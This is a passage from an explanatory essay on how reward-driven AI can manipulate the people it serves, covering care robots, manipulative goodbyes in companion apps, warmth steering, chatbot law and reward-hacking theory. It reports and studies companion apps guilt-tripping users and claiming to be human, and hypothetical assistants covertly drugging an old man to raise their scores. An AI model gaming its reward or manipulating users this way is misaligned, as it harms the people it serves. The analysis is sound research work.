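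The same difficulty arises in the debate about nudging, or steering people's choices without forbidding any of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could change the values people use to judge it, and suggested that they should approve of the nudge both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe their all-must-agree rule as a generalisation of his. Their rule brings back the problem of doing nothing.

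A more promising approach is to ask whether and how people want their wants to change. Someone who signs up for a course on opera doesn't yet love opera and can't say which composers she will prefer, but she has agreed to let a teacher influence her taste. The old man never agreed to the steering, and would probably have objected if the assistant had explained it. Carroll and colleagues say their model might capture this better if reward functions could also evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

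Consent can't be the only test of acceptable influence, because children don't choose their schooling and friends rarely ask permission before changing our tastes. How the influence works also matters. Suppose a friend takes the man birdwatching and he comes to love it. He has tried it for himself, can say what he likes about it, and can give it up and go back to cards. The friend would lose nothing by explaining his intentions. The assistant, by contrast, relied on moments when the man's resolve was weak and kept him from the experiences that might have changed his mind.

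Sharma and colleagues draw a similar line in their study of chatbot conversations. They don't count changed behaviour or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation may not have lost anything important. Their test depends partly on whether people still follow their own values, so it works well when the influence doesn't change those values but gives less guidance when it does.

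Even a person's explicit wishes about change can conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Refusing would honour the limits she set but override what she is asking for now, while obeying would mean her earlier request had no effect in exactly the situation she made it for.

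## Deception and paternalism by care and companion robots

Companies already sell machines meant to comfort people. A nursing home can buy a robot seal for its residents, and anyone with a phone can download a companion app that says it missed them. Critics argue that these machines deceive their users or take decisions away from them.

In most of these cases, people designed the deception, and no machine learned it in pursuit of a reward. A robotic seal programmed to coo can show how people respond to a comforting illusion, but not that an agent rewarded for their comfort would come up with the illusion.

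| Machine | Source of its behaviour | What the case can show |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seal | Mostly programmed, with a little learning from touch | Whether a comforting illusion helps people |
| Proposed carer robot for the home | Rules that its designers would choose | Which values a designer might put first |
| Commercial companion apps | Language models playing characters, trained in ways that are mostly secret | What the apps say and how people react |
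| Models made to seek relationships | A setting that researchers control | What a friendlier manner does to people over a month |
| Simulated companions | Learned from a reward | What a reward favours, if the simulated person is realistic |

### A seal that isn't alive

Paro is a furry robot shaped like a baby seal, developed by the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata. It moves its head, flippers and tail, and coos when someone strokes it. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of such devices, Paro has a basic built-in model of emotions that makes it appear happy, angry or sleepy, and it can learn to respond to a name. Its maker says it also tends to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it.

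That last feature is a small reward for approval, but Paro can only choose among a few movements and noises, so the reward has very little room to go wrong. Critics object instead to Paro looking like an animal that enjoys company, an appearance its designers gave it before anyone used it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about their relationship with it, and that everyone has a weak duty to see the world accurately. In 2006 he and Linda Sparrow argued that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that care homes short of money would use them to reduce human contact. They called it unethical to try to replace real company with an imitation. If a home bought robot pets and kept all its staff, residents wouldn't lose human company, but the objection about delusion would still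 apply.

One reply is that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it. Many adults talk to their cars and cry at films. Russell Blackford argued similarly against Sparrow in 2012 that sentimentality about robot pets is much like the minor self-indulgence people allow themselves every day, and that it is compatible with a commitment to truth.

The defence that users are only pretending is weak when the user has severe dementia and may really think the seal is alive. Defenders then have to argue that the comfort justifies the false belief. Someone who is frightened every afternoon, and who forgets any explanation within minutes, gains little from being told the truth. Human carers sometimes lie to people with dementia for the same reason. The Sparrows would answer that a good life involves more than pleasant feelings, as Nozick also concluded from his experience machine thought experiment.

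Amanda and Noel Sharkey included deception in a 2012 list of six concerns about robot care, along with the loss of human contact, privacy and liberty. They accepted that the benefits might sometimes outweigh these harms. In 2021 they added that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Their definition is broader than the usual one, which requires an intent to deceive, and it suits machines that learn, because training can produce misleading behavior that no engineer chose. The Sharkeys judge such deception by the harm it does.

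John Danaher, a legal philosopher, divided robotic deception into three kinds in 2020, according to what the robot misleads people about:

- **The outside world:** a home assistant tells an old man that his scan was clear when it wasn't.
- **A state the robot seems to have but lacks:** Paro wriggles as if it were pleased to see someone.
- **A state the robot has but hides:** a robot turns its face away to suggest privacy while another camera keeps recording.

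Danaher argues that Paro's apparent pleasure shouldn't count as deception. We judge whether other people are fond of us by how they behave, so if a robot consistently behaves as if it were fond of someone, he thinks we have no better standard for calling the fondness fake. He considers it much worse for a robot to hide abilities it has, and compares this to betrayal.

His argument depends on the word "consistently". A friend who is pleased to see you will also worry when you don't turn up, and Paro won't. A companion app might pass more tests like this than Paro does, but if it begs a user to stay because its maker earns money from longer conversations, it also hides that reason from them.

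### Does Paro help?

In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported the largest trial of Paro, a robotic seal, involving 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group had 15-minute sessions with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, a second had the same sessions with Paro's robotic features switched off, and a third received usual care. In video recordings, people looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. People given the working seal also showed slightly more pleasure and slightly less agitation than those receiving usual care.

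On a standard agitation questionnaire, however, the trial found no significant difference. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis from 2026, reports the difference between Paro and usual care as 1.89 points in Paro's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.81 points better to 2.02 points worse. Combining four Paro trials with 484 participants gave an effect on agitation of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.71. So Paro may reduce agitation moderately or not at all.

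*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews, includes a broader analysis by Ong and colleagues that combined 14 studies of Paro, other robots and lifelike baby dolls, with 1,256 participants in all. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 0.49 | Yes |
| Positive mood | 0.43 | Yes |
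| Agitation | −0.38 (less agitation) | Yes |
| Quality of life | 0.09 | No |
| Depression | 0.05 | No |

People given robot seals seem happier and more sociable, but their depression and quality of life don't measurably change. An agent rewarded for visible contentment would learn to hand out the seals, while one rewarded for quality of life would have little reason to. A pleasant quarter of an hour is still worth having, especially for somebody who has few of them, but it is a smaller benefit than defenders of comforting illusions might suggest.

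Some evidence suggests that the comfort doesn't depend on believing the seal is alive. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, another review, describes a ten-week study in which people with milder cognitive impairment gained more from Paro than those with more severe impairment. If the benefit came from mistaking Paro for a live animal, we might expect the most confused people to gain most. But severe dementia also makes it harder to engage with anything, so this evidence is weak.

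The Sparrows' worry that robots will reduce human contact is harder to test. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review, describes a study that compared Paro with a stuffed toy lion among 30 residents over 18 months. Interaction with staff increased in both groups, contrary to the Sparrows' fear, but the study was small and researchers organised the sessions.

A care home trying to save money may use the robot differently. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* assigned six facilities, with 85 participants, to one or three sessions a week for a month. The clearest benefit was to caregivers, whose burden fell significantly with three weekly sessions. The improvement in residents' symptoms could have been due to chance, and no group went without the robot. A less exhausted caregiver may have more time for conversation, or the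 home may decide it needs fewer caregivers.

### The tablet in the marmalade

A carer robot that can fetch, remind and report has more ways to interfere than a robotic seal does. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper (2014) considered a robot companion for frail older people who often live alone but are mentally competent. They wanted it to serve six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people keep or regain abilities), safety, privacy and social connectedness. These can conflict, most obviously when someone wants to do something risky. Sorell and Draper gave priority to autonomy, arguing that a competent 80-year-old is as entitled to take risks as any other adult. They proposed that designers build this priority into the robot, and their proposal doesn't involve a robot that learns from reward.

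The priority makes a difference when someone refuses medicine. Suppose the old man won't take the blood pressure tablet his doctor prescribed because it gets him up three times a night. His assistant could drop the subject. It could explain the risk, offer to ring the pharmacist about an alternative and accept his answer, in which case he takes about half the doses. Or it could hide the crushed tablet in his marmalade.

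In this invented example, his risk of a disabling stroke over ten years is 15% if he takes none of his tablets, 10% if he takes half and 5% if he takes them all. A stroke would reduce his empowerment from 3 bits to 1.

| What the assistant does | Health: chance of avoiding a stroke | Contentment, out of 10 | Choice: expected empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the subject | 85% | 7 | 2.7 bits |
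| Explains and accepts his answer | 90% | 6 | 2.8 bits |
| Hides the tablet in his marmalade | 95% | 4 | 2.9 bits |

A reward for the man's health favours hiding the tablet in his marmalade. A reward for his contentment favours dropping the subject, since he dislikes both the tablet and the lecture, and continues to do so until he has a stroke. A reward for preserving his choices, which was supposed to protect him, also favours hiding the tablet, because avoiding a stroke leaves him able to do more.

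The last column leaves out his loss of the choice whether to take the tablet. Explaining scores higher only if the designer counts that loss as more than 0.1 bits. Below that, the assistant drugs him because doing so scores as leaving him with more freedom.

If the assistant puts autonomy first, it doesn't have to set a rate for trading autonomy against health. It rules out hiding the medicine in the marmalade before it scores anything, and of the two options left, explaining scores higher on both health and choice. Guidance for care homes in England works in roughly this way. Staff may hide medicine in a resident's food only if the resident lacks the mental capacity to refuse it, and only after a formal decision that hiding it is in the resident's best interests.

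All of this relies on a fair judgement of the man's capacity. If the assistant makes that judgement and is rewarded for health, it gains by finding him confused, because it can then use the marmalade. The judgement needs to come from someone whose reward doesn't depend on the answer.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when people try to leave. If a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to go. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

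The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye chosen from a list. Two people coded the replies as manipulative or not.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted at something the user would miss. About one in eight manipulative replies described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

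An audit of replies can't establish why the apps send them. A developer might have scripted them, training for engagement might have produced them, or they might be ordinary role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a language model playing a possessive boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves.

Chai complicates the claim that engagement training causes manipulative goodbyes. Its researchers reported in 2023 that training its chatbots to keep people talking had lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Yet Chai had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that had any. Chai may have changed its models since 2023, or its training may have produced other ways of holding people's attention.

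The evidence that these replies work is much better, because it comes from a randomised experiment. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a reply the researchers wrote, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
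| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. The promise of one more thing worked by making people curious, and several of the others worked partly by making them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person had said again that they wanted to go.

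The experiment involved no learning, but an agent rewarded for seconds of conversation would receive six times as much reward from the teasing reply as from the polite one, including reward for the time people spent telling it to let them leave. In a later experiment by the same researchers, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it, and clingy or coercive replies had the strongest effect. An agent rewarded for keeping customers over a year might therefore drop the arm-grabbing reply, though it could well keep the milder tease.

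### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025) reported trials that lasted a month, compared with less than half an hour for the goodbye experiment. The trials showed that relationship-seeking AI can make people want more AI companionship. Hannah Rose Kirk, who had earlier led the paper that named social reward hacking, ran them with colleagues.

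The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added a multiple of it as the model ran:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × direction.

The model is very warm at λ = 1, where it expresses emotions and claims to have had experiences of its own, and cold and formal at λ = −1. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

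In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, yet their attachment to them grew. Over the month, people using these versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people using the colder ones, and this difference widened.

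About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 if they also talked about personal matters instead of politics.

The warmer versions also improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect faded, and after a month the researchers found no discernible benefit to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Paro similarly improves people's mood at the time, with little sign that it improves their lives overall. The warmer models did no measurable harm to average wellbeing, so the results don't support the most alarming accounts of AI companionship, though a trial of the general population could easily miss harm to a few vulnerable people.

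People who used the warmer versions for a month were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, although most participants still thought they aren't. In Danaher's view, the warm manner isn't deceptive in itself. But these models claimed experiences they had never had, which misleads people about the models' past whether or not they have feelings.

The fall from 11 points to 4 may matter most to designers. Developers usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, when a warm manner has its greatest advantage, so a reward based on those preferences would overvalue warmth. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a clear trend towards relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, and appeal and attachment both peaked near 0.5. Training on short-term approval could explain the trend,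 but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

### Loneliness in simulation

Only one of the cases here, a simulation, has agents that learn from a reward for wellbeing. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (2026), Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time. Short-term comfort helps at once, but repeated comfort causes harm that accumulates. Agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state. Adorno and colleagues compared them with agents trained on long-term wellbeing and concluded that designers should reward wellbeing or infer what people value.

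A simpler invented example shows how this can happen. A man's loneliness is 5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Each evening, an app can either comfort him for an hour or spend ten minutes encouraging him to ring a friend. Comforting him lowers his loneliness by 3 until bedtime but raises the next evening's starting level by 1. Encouraging him to ring a friend doesn't change his loneliness that evening, but it lowers the next evening's starting level by 1, to a minimum of 0.

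| Evenings counted | Total loneliness with comfort | Total loneliness with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 65 | 15 |

A reward for minutes of use always favours comfort, which earns 60 minutes each evening against 10 for encouragement. A reward for low loneliness also favours comfort if the app plans fewer than four evenings ahead, and favours encouragement only if it plans further. So rewarding wellbeing instead of engagement isn't enough if the designer measures wellbeing too soon.

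The result in both cases depends on the assumption that comfort does harm later, which Kirk's month-long trials give only limited support. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they did no worse than people who talked to the AI only once. Seeking a relationship made no difference to emotional health. A simulation also has direct access to the person's loneliness, while a real app has to rely on an estimate or on what the person reports, which the app can influence.

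### The law on companion chatbots

US states have written most of the law on companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The earliest laws deal mostly with disclosure and emergencies. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires safety measures, disclosures and, from July 2027, annual reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. New York's first companion law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

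Newer laws regulate how chatbots keep people's attention. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), the Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover engagement optimization and design. In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), the law requires independent safety audits and measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. It also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change the limits.

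New York went further in October with a law that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, also from 1 January 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, a companion may not suggest to a child that it is human or that the two of them have a relationship, make emotional appeals, or flatter the child. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Most of the manipulative goodbyes in the audit would probably be illegal if the user were a child. Gluck told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that some categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

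A ban on particular outputs has the same weakness as the filter that Williams and colleagues put on their booking chatbot. If the system is still rewarded for engagement, training can lead it to outputs the ban doesn't cover. A daily time limit is cruder but harder to get around, because it caps how much engagement the system can get.

Adults have less protection. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, records an exchange on 2 November 2026 in which a character on Character.ai was asked whether it was human and answered "Yes, I am". An adult who chose to talk to a fictional time traveller may be happy to play along, and a rule that characters must never claim to be human would spoil the game. But a lonely adult who asks in earnest needs to be told that the character is not human, and the wording of the question may not show which kind of user is asking.

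Enforcement has relied on lawsuits and existing consumer and privacy law. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million for breaching data protection rules (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

Character.ai had already settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide when it filed for bankruptcy that month. Forty attorneys general asked the court for protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that the company's limits on children's use were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. On 2 December the company named a winning bidder for the app and its AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful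 Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The states were still objecting to the sale ahead of a court hearing later that month. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports the states' claim that the sale includes the accounts of 2.1 million children and what those children told their companions.

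## Whether every such reward can be gamed

A chatbot that praised bad plans, a copilot that kept players from landing and an assistant that shut a bystander in a corner all earned high rewards for conduct their designers didn't want. Many researchers see these as cases of one general rule rather than separate mistakes that can each be fixed. If they are right, fixing one reward after another may never be enough.

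Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens to a proxy. Early in training, outputs that score well on the proxy are usually better. Further training pushes the model towards unusual outputs, which can score well on the proxy even though their true value is low. Contentment scores, thumbs-up ratings and counts of reachable squares are all proxies.

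"Every such reward can be gamed" could mean that an exploit always exists, or that a trained agent will find one and use it. Researchers have proved a good deal about whether exploits exist and much less about whether agents use them.

### How a wider search finds exploits

Suppose a designer generates N policies for the home assistant at random, tests each one in simulation and keeps the one with the highest contentment score. Suppose also that each policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the old man, say by sedating him, and that every policy that exploits him outscores every policy that doesn't. The designer then keeps an exploitative policy with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

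| Policies tried | Chance that the best one is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward is equally flawed in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. A designer who tried ten policies would usually get an honest assistant and might conclude that the reward was sound.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the true quality is also known. A text generator gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one on top. One answer taken at random has an average quality of 0.74. Taking the highest-scoring of five raises the average to 0.84, because a good answer usually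 scores highest. Taking the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because 87% of such batches contain at least one bad answer.

Both examples assume that the exploit is among the candidates. If one policy in a billion were an exploit, picking the best of 10,000 would select an exploit about once in 100,000 searches. But each round of training usually starts from the results of the last, so training can reach behaviour that was extremely rare at the start. In this way, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings went from giving slightly indulgent replies to recommending heroin.

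### Proxies that could never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for optimising it to be completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes things worse.

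Some simplified proxies pass this test. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a policy with a higher score never leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for the attic alone fails the test, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

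The safe proxy depends on the robot having a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The sole exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. An invented example with the home assistant shows why:

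| What the assistant does | True benefit | Contentment score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rings a friend | 4 | 6 |
| Arranges physiotherapy | 10 | 10 |
| Tosses a coin between nothing and physiotherapy | 5 | 5 |

The score ranks the first three actions correctly. The proxy is still hackable, because the coin toss does more good than ringing a friend but scores lower. To avoid this, a designer would have to get the distances between actions right as well as their order. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the theorem applies to them too.

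The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition of hackability counts any disagreement, however small, even one that no training process would ever encounter. In the table, the "hack" is to ring a friend, which leaves the man one point worse off than tossing a coin. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which other researchers built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

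*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy the designer started with. This standard is closer to what people worry about. Under it, ringing a friend isn't hacking if the assistant previously did nothing, but drugging the man's tea probably is.

### Leaving out something people care about

Designers often leave things out of a reward because those things are hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several features of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a robot whose reward includes only some of those features.

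Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Suppose the system starts at 2, 3, 6 and 7, a total of 18, and its reward is A + B. As the reward rises, the system might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total reaches its maximum of 20. But the reward keeps rising until A and B are each about 7.1 and diversity and wellbeing are both zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

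Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be much worse than this. Whichever features the reward includes, optimising it indefinitely will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and a feature the reward omits must be able to fall low enough.

An assistant rewarded for the old man's comfort and safety would therefore take away his privacy and his evenings out if they compete with comfort and safety. They often do, but not always. For example, his knee can get better without him losing any friends. The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit. It doesn't show how soon the damage begins, and in the recommender example the system might do good for some time first.

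More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, considered an extremely capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their assumptions, a safe reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome turns out to be attainable, and D depends on how far a safe result exceeds what the agent would produce with an arbitrary reward. If a safe result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary reward yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a trillion, the designer would then have to supply at least 2.3 trillion bits.

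This bound makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. People's wishes are more regular than that. For example, a man who objects to a sedative in his tea will also object to one in his coffee. Marklund and colleagues proved a version in which outcomes come in groups with the same value, and they argue that the number would remain enormous, but they left other kinds of generalisation for later work. Their theorem doesn't cover rewards that designers keep updating, or systems that stop learning before release. They also proved that a reward containing very little information can still do some good if the agent optimises it only gently.

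### When overoptimisation sets in

Developers would like to know how gently they need to optimize a reward. In experiments published in 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward and found that true quality first rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the influence reward also uses to compare probabilities.

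Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the turning point depends on the amount of data. A large language model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Much smaller models learned to imitate its preferences from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The greatest achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

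√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. The predicted effect of M matched the experiments closely. Extra data helps very slowly, though. By this formula, 300,000 comparisons support a gain only about 40% larger than 600 do.

Decline isn't inevitable even with a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treated the score as the sum of true value and error. Suppose the two are independent. If both have light tails, as people's heights do, a very high score usually reflects some real value. With two bell curves of equal width, on average half of an unusually high score comes from true value. If the error has a heavy tail, as wealth does, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error, and true value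 is no better than average. Kwa and colleagues' tests of two language reward models mostly suggested light tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether overoptimising is merely useless or harmful.

A sedative inflates the score and harms the man at the same time, so it is a poor assumption that the score's error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that the true value still keeps rising with the score if the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more. But they also constructed a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is small. In one version, doubling an already high score cuts the expected true value to about a quarter.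 Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the worst case in their model, but limiting the score wouldn't necessarily help here. The home assistant's score never exceeds 1, and a recording from the man's last birthday can still earn the full score.

### People as the thing measured

Most of this theory would apply equally to a machine that heats a room, which could raise its reward by warming only the thermometer. But people, unlike rooms, have beliefs, and a reward that depends on their reactions can be raised by changing those beliefs. A false all-clear from the hospital produces real relief, so a more accurate measure of relief wouldn't reveal that the all-clear was false.

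People also adapt, which can protect them or make things worse. They stop listening to someone they catch lying. But the man who has come to prefer the sofa no longer objects to what the assistant did to him. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, no answer could alter the judge's preferences, so their formula gives developers no guidance about an assistant that can change them.

The reward often depends on the judgement of the person being helped. An engineer can lock a thermometer in a cage to prevent tampering, but nobody can stop an assistant that runs the old man's home from being able to influence his judgement. His reports also reflect his beliefs about what is good for him. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues point out that rewards often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will get it for them. For example, he might praise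 the assistant for making him do his knee exercises because he hopes to walk to the card club. An assistant that maximises exercise could then keep him at home doing them on club nights.

### An agent may not want its reward

The theory so far concerns which policies score highest, but a trained agent might not care about its score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents, because reward reinforces whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking may have been about pizza rather than reward. He later specified that the essay concerns methods that adjust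 an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

Some learners, such as people, don't simply pursue reward. Byrnes accepts that many people refuse addictive drugs. Some also take disulfiram or naltrexone, which he describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. That is admirable in a person, but he asks readers to imagine being the programmer. An agent that edits the reward its programmer wrote is harder to predict and correct.

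Turner's argument makes some kinds of gaming less likely than others. An assistant that has learned to value the man's smiles may have no interest in writing a 1 into its own memory, but it could still sedate him because that produces smiles. The chatbots that learned to encourage bad habits didn't need to want high ratings, since training reinforced whichever replies had earned them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also reports early signs that agents can come to care about something like reward, and argues that closely related motives are at least as plausible.

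### Exploits that training never finds

An agent also can't learn from the reward for an action it has never taken, and an exploit might go untried for a long time. If an exploit comes up by chance once in a billion tries, an agent has only about a 1% chance of finding it in ten million tries.

In the dispute over Silver and Sutton's plan for rewards that users can adjust, Byrnes answered that good learners eventually discover what their rewards favour, as people discovered ice cream. Skalse and colleagues give a reason to expect such discoveries to come suddenly. Reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies, so a better training method can produce entirely new behaviour. In one widely used simulation of a running animal, improved training led to cartwheels so far beyond earlier performance that they broke the simulator. A reward may therefore have seemed safe for years because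 the agents were poor at maximising it.

An agent that plans also doesn't need to discover an exploit by accident. It can read the leaflet in a packet of sedatives and work out what would happen if it gave them to someone. Whether it acts on this depends on how its value function rates the plan. Inexperience therefore protects most when agents search little or stop learning before release. It protects less when an assistant goes on learning for years in somebody's home, where seeing the effect of one prescribed dose could be enough to teach it the exploit.

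### Correction during development

Designers usually revise a bad reward. Byrnes calls their cycle of training, checking and changing the reward "the usual agent debugging loop". His example is a boat in the game *CoastRunners* that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A designer could reward it for passing markers along the course, or remove the objects that give the points.

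This method has worked fairly well. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o within three days, but the public had already used it. Byrnes himself expected companies to correct the lying and cheating of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, without needing any new ideas.

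Some theory also supports this approach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person who keeps replacing an incomplete reward can make steady gains if each new reward covers what the person currently cares about most. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not waste resources or interfere with the person's ability to change the reward.

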